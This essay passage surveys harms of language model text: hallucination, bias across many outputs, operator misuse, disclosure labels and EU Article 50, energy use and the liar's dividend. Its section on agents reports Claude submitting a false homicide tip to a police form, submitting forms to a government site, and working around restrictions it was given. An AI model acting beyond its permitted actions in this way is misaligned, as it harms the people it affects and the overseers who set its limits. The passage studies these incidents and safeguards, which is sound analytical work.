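The bound on pre-training errors is also limited because it applies to calibrated models, and post-training can make a model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a database of answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. However, such a system couldn't write a profile of a councillor.

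Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, study the tension between avoiding errors and covering the range of valid outputs. In their model, a learner gets random examples of valid text and a list of candidate sets. One of these is the full set of valid texts, but the learner isn't told which. It should eventually produce nothing invalid, yet be able to produce every valid text it hasn't seen. They prove that for most lists of candidates, a large class of generators, including those that predict the next token, cannot do both.

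For example, suppose that every whole number is valid, except that one might be forbidden. After a million random examples, the number 5,817 hasn't come up. It may be forbidden, or it may just not have appeared yet. A generator risks an error if it can produce 5,817, and risks leaving out a valid number if it can't. More examples will settle the question for 5,817, but there will always be other numbers that haven't appeared.

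The proof assumes that the learner receives only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues show that both goals are achievable, for any countable list of candidates, if the learner also receives examples labelled as invalid. Post-training supplies some feedback of this kind when raters mark down false answers. Even the original result doesn't make any particular falsehood inevitable, so the model could still have avoided the word "convicted" in the councillor's profile.

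### Hallucination rates in 2026

Published hallucination rates differ mostly because testers count different things. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from October 2026, divides wrong answers by all questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a similar ratio for facts so obscure that models often lack them. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) gave five models about 40,000 programming prompts each and counted how many of the packages the models named didn't exist. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks answers against artificial worlds whose contents the testers know completely. Its figures below come from the 12 hardest settings, which the testers chose because at least five models had hallucinated at least 20 per cent of the time in each.

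| Test | What the rate is a share of | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Questions not answered correctly | Gemini 4 Argon 4%, Gemini 4 Carbon 11%, Command A+ 14% |
| *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* | Wrong answers and refusals together | GPT-5 mini and nano 3–4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro as low as 10%, Gemini 3 Flash 35% |
| *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* | Software packages named | Claude Haiku 4.5 3.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.8%, GPT-5.4-mini 5.0% |
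| *HalluWorld* | Answers in the hardest settings | GPT-5.5 17.1%, Claude Opus 4.6 17.8%, GPT-5.4-mini 34.1% |

Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 11 per cent and a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, of 54. Together the two figures imply that the model got about 59 per cent of the questions right and 5 per cent wrong, and declined or only partly answered the rest. The hallucination rate is therefore not the percentage of answers that were wrong, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

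Models have improved quickly at factual recall. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. The 2026 version is harder because it leaves out questions that had become too easy. The rate of invented packages has not improved in the same way. The best of the five models had a rate of 3.63 per cent, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59 per cent in 2024. None of the five is among the strongest models of late 2026, so these results are weak evidence about the frontier, but people write a lot of software with cheaper models.

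Rankings can also depend on the denominator. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages per package named, but the lowest per response, at 2.15 per cent. It refused nearly a third of the prompts, and those responses named no packages.

### What remedies can change

Training models to decline when they are unsure probably accounts for much of the progress on recall. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, when GPT-4.1 lacked a fact, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 98 to 99 per cent of the time, compared with 3 to 4 per cent for the small GPT-5 models. Models that decline more usually also give fewer correct answers. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested three older OpenAI models that hallucinated on 30 to 50 per cent of items. Instructing GPT-4o to decline when unsure reduced its hallucination rate to zero, but it then refused 10 per cent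 of the questions it could have answered. A separate check that blocked doubtful answers refused none of those questions, but left a hallucination rate of 18 to 24 per cent. Using both methods reduced the rate to at most 4 per cent.

All these methods rely on signs of uncertainty. If the training data repeat a false rumour about the councillor, a model may state it confidently in two separate answers, and a check for agreement between them will miss the error.

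Retrieval, or using a search tool, helps more with missing facts. An editor's system could look up the councillor's record instead of relying on the model's weights. But the fetched page may be wrong, or the model may misread it. The legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested still hallucinated after looking up sources. Kalai and colleagues add that accuracy scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing, and that searching doesn't help a model count letters.

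Output filters are better suited to slurs and weapon recipes than to falsehoods. A filter is typically a second model that checks text before the user sees it and can block it. It can often recognise a method for making a nerve agent from the words alone, but the wording of a claim that someone was convicted of a crime doesn't show whether the claim is true. A broad filter also catches innocent requests, so a biology student's homework question may be sent to a fallback model.

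It is hard to tell from published tests how often models produce dangerous text in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a document on the model's safety, reports how often the model avoided disallowed output on prompts that OpenAI chose because earlier models had handled them badly. These scores are useful for comparing models, but OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

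Victims can't ask for a correction until they find out what the model wrote. The provider then can't simply edit one statement in the model's weights. It can train the model further, supply a reliable source through retrieval, or block outputs that contain the person's name, which also blocks true statements and affects anyone who shares the name. None of these measures informs people who have already read the accusation. Correction works best when the model repeats the same error, because a complaint about one false answer does nothing about different ones. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

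### Bias over many outputs

European data protection authorities tend to treat hallucination as a problem of accuracy. Li, Yi and Chen object that text can mislead without containing a factual error, for instance by presenting one viewpoint so consistently that readers assume everyone shares it. Bias can often be seen only by comparing many texts.

Suppose a publisher asks a model for 1,000 children's stories about a surgeon without specifying the surgeon's gender, and the surgeon is a man in 900 of them. Each story is reasonable on its own, since plenty of surgeons are men. But a child who reads several dozen may conclude that surgery is a man's job.

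The two-step test gives the wrong answer here if we change only one story. With 899 male surgeons instead of 900, the child learns the same lesson, so the harm appears not to depend on the output. As with the two newspapers that printed the same false claim, the solution is to change the outputs together. The provider could feasibly have trained a model that produced a more even mix, so the harm depends on the outputs as a set. It also depends on use, because the publisher could have counted the surgeons and edited some of the stories. If 1,000 parents had each requested one story, none of them could have seen the pattern or changed it much by editing.

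This differs from an error rate because each false accusation on the news site hurts a particular person, whereas perhaps none of the surgeon stories hurts anyone by itself. Corvi and colleagues might disagree, since they argue that an output that reproduces a harmful social hierarchy entrenches it as soon as the system generates the text. Their account works well for an explicit generalisation about gay men or bisexual people, but it is harder to apply to a story about one male surgeon, which contains no claim about women. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that erasure, the failure to recognise that a group exists, is especially hard to identify because it often consists of something missing.

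A low temperature setting can make a pattern stronger in a model's output than it was in the training data. Suppose a model writing stories about a surgeon gives "he" a probability of 70 per cent and "she" 30 per cent. At a temperature of 1, the surgeon will be male in about 70 per cent of the stories. Halving the temperature raises this to about 84 per cent, and at zero every surgeon is male. Even a model whose probabilities matched the real share of male surgeons would therefore exaggerate that share at low temperatures.

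A filter that checks one story at a time would pass all 1,000. To find the pattern, an auditor has to run the same request many times and tally the results, or change only a name in the request and compare the results. The provider can then adjust the training or the pre-prompt, but it needs a target, such as the current share of women among surgeons or an even split. The current share is a more accurate picture of the profession, but an even split may be better for the children reading the stories.

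## Harms that depend on how the text is used and published

Suppose the chatbot's profile of the councillor is true and friendly, and contains nothing private. While the draft stays on the editor's computer, it harms nobody. If a student hands it in as coursework, it deceives the examiner. If the councillor's opponents post it as if she had written it, voters may think she is boastful. If somebody pastes it 400 times under the paper's other stories, readers can't find one another's comments. The text is the same each time, so a more accurate or more polite model would not have prevented these harms.

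### What the operator decides

Some harms depend on what an operator uses the text for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes North Korean operatives who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies, which brought in money for their government despite sanctions. Honest applicants want the same job applications and code from a chatbot, so the harm came from who sent them and where the wages went. A provider can rarely tell this from one request, but it may notice a pattern in an account's activity over several weeks.

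The operator also decides who will see the text. A chatbot's advice about a divorce may help the person who asked for it but humiliate her if her colleagues read it. In July 2025 *Fast Company* reported that Google searches were turning up nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations, some of them about mental health. Users had created links to share the conversations and ticked a box that let search engines find them, perhaps without understanding what it did. OpenAI soon withdrew the option. The users chose the audience, but OpenAI had designed the box, so a provider can influence how output is used without changing the output itself. Derczynski and colleagues advise anyone assessing a model to ask beforehand how public its outputs will be.

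Review before release matters only if something is wrong with the text. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* distributed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, ten of which didn't exist. One of the invented books was a novel credited to Isabel Allende, a real author. A freelance writer had used a chatbot and hadn't checked the list, and neither the company that sold the supplement to newspapers nor the *Sun-Times* caught the mistake. The false titles and the failure to check them together caused the harm. Looking up 15 titles takes a few minutes, so nobody here could claim that checking was infeasible, as the news site with 10,000 articles might.

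Text that a person has reviewed can still mislead readers about who wrote it. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 generated comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The researchers read each comment before posting it but didn't tell the forum that the comments were machine-written. Some were written as if by invented people, including a trauma counsellor and a victim of sexual assault. Many members would not have argued with software had they known. A label would have let them choose, but it would also have ruined the experiment, which was meant to measure how persuasive the comments were in ordinary conditions.

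Falsely attributing generated text to a real person also harms that person. In September 2026, the *Guardian* reported, Meta's Oversight Board ordered Facebook to remove a generated video that faked a Scottish Labour councillor's views on refugees. Generated text can be just as convincing. Strasser (2023), in *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated Large Language Models*, describes a version of GPT-3 that she and her colleagues trained further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. When experts on Dennett saw one of his answers beside four from the model, they picked out his 51 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. The team had asked Dennett's permission, given him the final say over which outputs to publish, and labelled every output as machine-made. Without those steps, someone could have published the same answers as a new interview with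 him.

Labeling a simulation as software doesn't remove every problem with imitating someone. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical online class that offers students a simulation of a particular teaching assistant. The students know that it is software, but if it is rude to them, they may still think less of the real assistant. They may also learn to be abusive to the simulation. Even if no student is deceived, it remains a separate question whether the real assistant agreed to the simulation or is paid for it.

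Finally, the operator decides how much text to send. The curl project, which maintains a free program for transferring data over the internet, used to pay for reports of security flaws. Its leader, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's reports seemed to be worthless AI text and that only about 5 per cent had identified a real flaw. Three or four people spent half an hour or more on each report, so one generated in a few minutes could take up at least an hour and a half of skilled work. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

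Most of those reports were wrong, so better outputs would have helped. But accurate reports also take time to read, and enough of them would overwhelm a small team. No single sender caused the overload, and the team would have been almost as busy without any one of them. As with the 1,000 stories about surgeons, the two-step test works here only if it changes many reports at once.

Rules for reporting AI incidents can miss such harms for a similar reason. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out that SB 53, a Californian law on advanced models, refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding up small ones. They contrast this with EU rules that require financial firms to group computer failures with the same root cause. In one of their test cases, the Grok chatbot generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people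 per hour. They suggest that one such image might score 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, while millions together reach 4 or 5.

### Malicious, careless and undisclosed use

A malicious operator wants the harm, or wants something they can get only by deceiving or hurting somebody. A careless operator doesn't want the harm but skips a feasible check. In merely undisclosed use, the text is sound and the operator means well but doesn't tell readers that a machine wrote it, though they would have wanted to know.

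The difference matters mostly for prevention. A better checking procedure would have helped the *Sun-Times*, but it would only help a fraudster write a more convincing letter. A duty to label generated text is useful when the operator is willing to obey it. Only the provider and the employers could realistically have stopped the North Korean job applicants, the provider by closing their accounts and the employers by checking their identities.

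One text can involve more than one kind of misuse. In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee of about 440,000 Australian dollars for a report to the Australian government that cited nonexistent academic works and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's corrected version disclosed the use of a generative AI tool, which the original had not mentioned. Checking the references would have removed the errors but left the government unaware of the AI use, while disclosure might have prompted somebody to look for the errors but would not have corrected them. The Zurich experiment is harder to classify. The researchers didn't want to hurt anyone, but their deception was deliberate, so "merely undisclosed" seems too mild.

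Personal email is a better example of merely undisclosed use. McIlroy-Young and colleagues consider a person who trains a model on her own messages and lets it answer her friends. Even if each reply is accurate and close to what she would have written, her friends may be worse off, because they take the effort she puts into writing as a sign that she cares about them. If the model is a little more polite than she is, they may also get a false impression of her. Nobody expects such effort from an electricity company answering a question about a meter reading. Whether non-disclosure harms readers therefore depends on what they could reasonably expect, just as harm to the blogger whose posts a developer took depends on whether the blogger could expect to be asked.

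Undisclosed use is also difficult to prove. Strasser reviews an experiment by Clark and colleagues (2021) in which people judged whether short stories, news articles and recipes were written by a person or a machine. They were right 58 per cent of the time with GPT-2 and 50 per cent with GPT-3, which is no better than chance. Those models are very old now, but there is little reason to think that untrained readers do better with their successors. Detection software did better at the time. DetectGPT, one method Strasser describes, was right in over 95 per cent of cases, but its users had to know which model might have written the text.

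Even a detector that correctly classifies 95 per cent of both human and machine-made stories can accuse many innocent writers. If a magazine receives 1,000 stories, of which 100 are machine-made, the detector will catch 95 of those but also flag 45 of the 900 that people wrote. Nearly a third of the flagged stories will therefore be human work, and as Strasser points out, their writers may have no way to prove it.

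### How readers respond to disclosure

Disclosing AI use is the obvious remedy for undisclosed use, but it tends to reduce other people's trust in the person who discloses it. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments in which people judged professors, managers, analysts, designers and others who did or didn't disclose that they had used AI. In one, students trusted a professor who disclosed using AI for grading about 16 per cent less than one who disclosed nothing. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and it fell less, but still fell, among people who liked technology. People whose AI use was exposed by somebody else were trusted even less than those who disclosed it themselves.

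This creates a dilemma for honest operators, because the penalty falls on them for certain and on the others only if they are caught. Let $d$ be the trust someone loses by disclosing, $x$ the larger amount lost through exposure, and $q$ the chance of exposure. Someone who cares only about being trusted does better by hiding AI use when

$$q < \frac{d}{x}.$$

If a writer loses 16 points by disclosing and 24 (an invented figure) by being exposed, hiding has the smaller expected loss unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. For one email or essay, that chance is probably far lower. The risk is greater for a newspaper. If each of 50 undisclosed articles has a 2 per cent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is about 64 per cent, and readers may then doubt everything else the paper has published.

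In *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"*, Toff and Simon (2025) showed 1,483 Americans AI-generated news articles, with or without a label saying they were AI-generated. Here too, readers trusted the labelled news less, even though they didn't rate the articles as less accurate or less fair. Listing the sources behind an article largely removed the effect.

Altay and Gilardi (2024) asked nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain to judge headlines. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that the label lowered perceived accuracy whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. The label had this effect because readers assumed that AI had written the whole article without supervision. Readers would therefore trust an editor's own reporting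 less if it carried the label, even if she had only used a chatbot to tidy it.

Labels also do little to protect readers from persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a policy, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference, although about 95 per cent of the people who saw one believed it. These findings are compatible with the loss of trust in the other experiments, since a reader can think less of a writer and still find the argument convincing. A label would therefore probably not have stopped the Zurich comments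 from changing minds, but it would have let people decide whether to take part, which is a good enough reason to require one.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires some of this disclosure. Deployers must disclose that a text is artificially generated or manipulated if they publish it "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The disclosure must be clear, and readers must get it by the time they first see the text. Providers have a separate duty to mark their systems' output in a form that software can detect.

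The deployer doesn't have to disclose anything if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Both conditions are necessary. The newspaper doesn't have to label the councillor's profile if an editor reads it and the paper takes editorial responsibility for it. If the software posts the profile before anyone has read it, the paper must label it, even though the paper has an editor. An anonymous professional site that reviews its articles must also label them if nobody is responsible for them. A separate exception covers uses that the law authorises for fighting crime.

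The exception makes sense if the purpose is to make someone responsible for what the public reads. It does much less for a reader who wants to know whether a person wrote the article. The Act doesn't set a standard for how thorough the review must be, so an editor who read the profile quickly and missed the false conviction could argue that no label was necessary, though a regulator might not accept that. Private emails, coursework and job applications fall outside this duty because nobody publishes them to inform the public.

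The exception may also change what a label means. If publishers label only what the law requires, most labelled articles will be unreviewed, and the assumption that Altay and Gilardi found among readers will become roughly correct. A newspaper that also labels the articles it has reviewed will then look careless. It could avoid this by adding a sentence or two to the standard label to explain what the software did and who checked the article.

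The duty on public-interest text has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). An amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). It postponed most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as lifts to August 2028. Ropes & Gray describe Article 50 as largely untouched. The main concession was that providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking output.

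That period has now ended. Cobalt, another law firm, notes that nobody has to mark content that was already in circulation before 2 August, although the European Commission recommends it where technically feasible. The Commission adopted guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July and has published a voluntary code of practice. The duty is only four months old, so it is too early to know how many publishers obey it or how regulators will treat a superficial review.

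### Agents that send or file text themselves

A newspaper editor can normally read a text before deciding what to do with it. An agent's operator may not get that chance, because the agent's output can be a command to fill in and submit a form, which the agent carries out before anyone reads it. The second step of the test, which holds the output fixed and changes the use, still works, but the operator can change the use only by changing what the agent is allowed to do.

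Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended. In the best-known case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the form for tips. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reproduces the message, which begins "I may have information regarding this case" and claims that the writer had seen somebody matching the description near a street named on the page. The site gave no description of the killer, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out, and the model left the name and contact fields empty.

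The police found the tip marked as spam and said that it had never reached investigators, so it probably didn't harm the murder inquiry. A detective might have wasted hours on it if the spam filter had let it through. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say they heard about it on 7 October, and they called the delay "unacceptable". A newspaper can correct an article when a reader complains, but the police couldn't have complained about the tip because they didn't know it was machine-made.

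Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, which is plausible. The harm depended on how the text was used, because the same message would have been harmless fiction in a spreadsheet of sample tasks but was a false report about a murder on a police form. A different output, such as leaving the form alone, would also have prevented the problem, so the text and the permission to submit it were both causes.

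Anthropic's instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but by its own account they "did not rule out form submissions". Banning form submissions too might have been enough in this case, but it would not always be, because a model can fail to follow an instruction. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions another case, in which Claude submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to Claude's tendency to work around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

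An instruction is part of the model's input, so it makes some outputs less likely without ruling them out. A model that was told not to submit forms, and complied on a hypothetical 99.9 per cent of pages, would still submit about ten forms over 10,000 pages. A restriction in the software around the model, such as a browser that can't send forms, doesn't depend on what the model outputs, although it can have flaws.

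Anthropic has moved towards restrictions of this second kind. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic built tools that blocked all the cases in its report when it tested them. The company also acknowledged that alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves, is not yet sufficient on its own. However, blocking known cases is a fairly easy test, and the next unintended action may look different. For this task, a saved copy of the police site would have been safer still, because a form submitted on it would not have reached the police.

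Most operators can't disconnect an agent from the web, because they want it to do things there. According to the help page for its browser agent, Anthropic instead bars Claude from specific activities, including trading stocks, entering sensitive data and collecting images of faces. It also recommends a separate browser profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts, and advises users to review proposed actions before approving them. Like the newspaper editor, these users can step in after the text is written but before it is used, though this helps little if they approve whatever appears on the screen.

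Nobody can carefully approve thousands of actions a day, so it makes sense to reserve approval for those that are hard to undo. The local newspaper might let its agent save drafts freely, because an editor can delete them. It might require approval before the agent publishes a profile on the website, since readers will see it before the paper can take it down. An email to every subscriber can't be recalled, so the paper may prefer to let only its staff send one.

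## Problems present whatever the model says and however it is used

A newspaper that restricts its agent and reads every draft does nothing for the blogger whose posts a developer took for training, because the developer had finished with them long before the paper opened the chatbot. Her complaint doesn't depend on the model's output or its use, and neither do several others that arise at different points. While a model is being made, developers take text without consent, contractors pay annotators badly, and training uses electricity. Running the model then uses more electricity, and water, with every request, whatever the answer. And because anyone can now get fluent text from a machine, readers can no longer assume that a person wrote what they are reading, even if they have never used a model themselves.

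### Costs of making the model

A blogger whose posts were used to train a model may complain that nobody asked her, that nobody paid her, or both. Licences can deal with both complaints for a big publisher. Sadeddine and colleagues look for a way to pay smaller creators but conclude that the problem is still open. Music platforms pay rights holders whenever someone plays a song, but it is much harder to tell which web pages contributed to a chatbot's answer. Payment also wouldn't settle every case. Indigenous scholars whom Chen and colleagues cite object to developers collecting a community's knowledge without its permission. Whether the law allows such training is a separate question.

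The blogger may also lose visitors, and the advertising income they bring, if people get their answers from a chatbot instead. This loss doesn't entirely belong in this category, because it depends partly on what the chatbot says. A reply that named her blog and linked to it might have sent her a reader.

Annotators rank a model's answers and label violent or hateful text so that the model learns to refuse. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 450,000 such workers worldwide, with median pay of $2.10 an hour, and a 17 per cent fall in the price of annotation tasks between 2022 and 2024. These figures are rough, because they are second-hand and a worldwide median hides large differences between countries. Chen and colleagues also cite psychologists who found symptoms resembling post-traumatic stress among people who label graphic material. If the labelling succeeds, users see fewer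 hateful outputs, so preventing an output-dependent harm to users exposes these workers to harm.

Whether low pay counts as a harm depends on what it is compared with, as in the example of Batman's golf clubs. An annotator who would otherwise earn $1.50 an hour is better off with the job, so on a simple counterfactual account the low wage doesn't harm her. People who call it exploitation are comparing it with something else, such as a wage she could live on. The psychological damage is easier to classify, because it leaves her with an injury she didn't have before.

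Training a leading model can also emit thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide before any customer uses it, according to Chen and colleagues.

### Energy and water for each request

Google has published one of the few detailed accounts of the energy used to answer a request. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the electricity used by the machines behind the Gemini app in May 2025 and divided it by the number of prompts. The median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), about as much as nine seconds of television. Of this, AI chips used 0.14 Wh, ordinary processors and memory 0.06 Wh, machines kept ready for busy periods 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overheads 0.02 Wh. Counting only the chips, and only in Google's most efficient data centres, would have given 0.10 Wh.

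Elsworth and colleagues also report figures that OpenAI and the French company Mistral published in mid-2025:

| Provider | Per request | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini) | 0.24 Wh; 0.26 mL of water; 0.03 g of CO₂ equivalent | Median text prompt. Includes idle machines, cooling and the manufacture of the hardware (for emissions only). Excludes training, outside networks and users' devices |
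| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 0.34 Wh; 0.3 mL of water | An "average" prompt, with no method given |
| Mistral (Le Chat) | 45 mL of water; 1.14 g of CO₂ equivalent | A 400-token answer, from a life-cycle assessment |

Mistral's water figure is about 170 times Google's. Google counts only the water that evaporates in cooling its own data centres, while a life-cycle assessment usually also counts water used by power stations and chip factories. This difference probably explains much of the gap. Chen and colleagues cite a far higher figure, over 500 mL per thousand tokens in some data centres. That may be a misreported version of an academic estimate for the older GPT-3, which was 500 mL for 10 to 50 whole responses.

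Google lowers its emissions figure to account for the clean electricity it buys. If calculated from the average electricity mix of the grids that supply its data centres, emissions for the same prompt would be about 0.09 grams, nearly three times as much.

The energy figure is a median because a few heavy requests would pull up an average. That makes it a fair guide to how much energy a short question uses, but a poor basis for estimating Google's total, since the heavy requests use a disproportionate share of the electricity. It is also a poor guide to the energy use of agents, which may call a model hundreds of times during one task.

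The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). A billion median Gemini prompts a day would use about 0.09 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.0003 per cent of that total. Data centres of all kinds use between 1 and 2 per cent, thousands of times more, so short chats account for very little of their consumption.

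These numbers are small but growing quickly. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres' electricity demand rose by 17 per cent that year, while total electricity demand rose by 3 per cent. The trade publication Enlit, covering the same research, reports that demand from data centres that focus on AI rose by 50 per cent. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that these AI-focused centres' electricity use will triple.

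Enlit adds that the energy needed for each AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If each task took a tenth of the energy while AI-focused data centres used 50% more energy in total, they must have done about 15 times as much work. This estimate is rough because those data centres also train models.

Training accounts for a smaller share of a popular model's carbon emissions than people often assume. Suppose that training a model emitted 5,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and that each request emits 0.03 grams. About 170 billion requests would emit as much as training did, and a service that answers a billion requests a day would reach that total in less than six months.

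Every request to a language model uses electricity, even one the model refuses. Longer answers take more computing, so a shorter profile of the councillor would have saved a little electricity. But generating the profile uses the same amount whether the editor publishes it or deletes it.

The emissions from one request harm nobody in particular. As with the flood of reports that curl received, the damage comes from the very large number of them. Water use is a more local problem, and a litre matters more in a drought. Google says that its new data centres in places short of water will normally use air cooling. However, water cooling uses less electricity, so a data centre that avoids it to save local water may draw more power from the grid.

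### When people can dismiss a true report as fake

Suppose a newspaper publishes a genuine email in which a councillor offers a friend a council contract, and the councillor claims that a chatbot must have written it. Nobody ran a model, so there is no output to correct or operator to restrain. For her denial to be plausible, readers need only know that a machine could have written such an email. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron call the advantage she gains from such doubt the liar's dividend.

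Politicians already make such claims about video. In September 2025, President Trump said that a clip of someone throwing bags out of a White House window was probably AI-generated, although his staff had confirmed that it was real (Smith, 2025). Hany Farid, a forensics expert, found that the shadows were physically consistent and saw no sign of the watermarks that AI tools sometimes add. Trump also described the tactic himself, saying, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI" (Newsday, 2025).

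Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling real reports fake. In five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, they showed 15,287 American adults a real report of an embarrassing or insensitive remark by one of four politicians, two from each main party. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others read an invented response that falsely called the report fake, either by stressing how hard it has become to know what is true or by accusing opponents of a smear. Everyone then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

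After participants read written reports, stressing uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and political psychologists regard an effect of 0.2 as medium-sized. In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. Even people who favoured the other party became less hostile.

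Video was harder to dismiss. Two of the experiments included video, giving four comparisons, and only one showed a significant gain, of 0.14 standard deviations for blaming opponents, just after the November 2022 elections. People may find video more believable, but Schiff and colleagues point out that the wording also differed. The politician in the video condition claimed that somebody had made a deepfake, which is a bolder statement than denying a written story.

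Falsely calling a true report fake therefore wins politicians support, at least when the report is text, but these experiments don't show that language models are the reason. Politicians were calling reports fake news long before chatbots existed, and all the data date from before most people had used ChatGPT. In the remaining experiment, a false claim of fakery earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology, but its lead over a plain denial was small enough to be chance. If a plain denial works just as well, the councillor could have escaped blame for her email with one in 2015, and the harm fails the check that it would not have happened without the model. Schiff and colleagues suggest that plain denials may instead have become more believable because everyone knows how easy faking is, but their results can't settle which explanation is right.

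A later experiment found a much larger effect for video. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, real footage of an American state politician slurring a speech, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk (*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026). Participants who read a false claim by the politician that the video was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership ability 1.22 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read an apology.

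That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because an apology concedes the allegation. Without a group that read no response, we can't tell how much the lie raised the ratings and how much the apology lowered them. Those who read the lie suspected manipulation more, by 0.94 points on a similar scale, but this suspicion accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22 points. The experiment doesn't replicate the earlier comparisons with silence, but it suggests that the tactic may now work against video too.

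### Honest writers who cannot prove it

A writer who did her own work may be accused of having a machine write it. Strasser argues that the text alone can no longer show who or what wrote it, and that only watching someone write can. Universities can do this by bringing back supervised exams, but a magazine can't watch everyone who submits a story.

Watermarks, hidden signatures that some providers add to generated text, can't reliably show whether a person or a model wrote something. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes current techniques for identifying AI content as helpful but often easy to circumvent. Even a watermark that nobody could remove would identify only text from the system that added it, and text without one could still have come from a system that doesn't use watermarks.

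Readers already publicly accuse books of being machine-written. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analysed 863 critical Amazon reviews of bestselling books and found that 4.4 per cent of the reviewers suspected a machine had written the book. The figure was 5.7 per cent for gardening books and 35.1 per cent for books about generative AI, though the latter is only 13 of 37 reviews. Some reviewers had good evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow writing.

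Dibia didn't check whether the suspicions were right. Some of the accused writers are presumably innocent, since most readers can't reliably recognise machine-written text. People who use language models for writing every day do much better. A gardener whose book came out before ChatGPT can cite the publication date in their defence, which nobody publishing a first book now can do.

Suspicion of AI use can harm honest writers even when nobody voices it. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2019) on Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Participants trusted hosts less when their profiles were labeled as written with an AI assistant. According to Dibia, the penalty appears where readers believe that some texts are machine-written and others are not, which is now the case on most of the internet.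 A host who writes every word herself can therefore lose bookings because other hosts use AI.

The penalty may fade as readers get used to machine-written text. A larger experiment by Li and Yang (2024) found no significant effect of labels on credibility. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels lowered accuracy ratings, but less so among people whose attention had first been drawn to the use of AI in writing. A fading penalty would help the Airbnb host but not a student, whose examiner would still need to know who wrote the essay.

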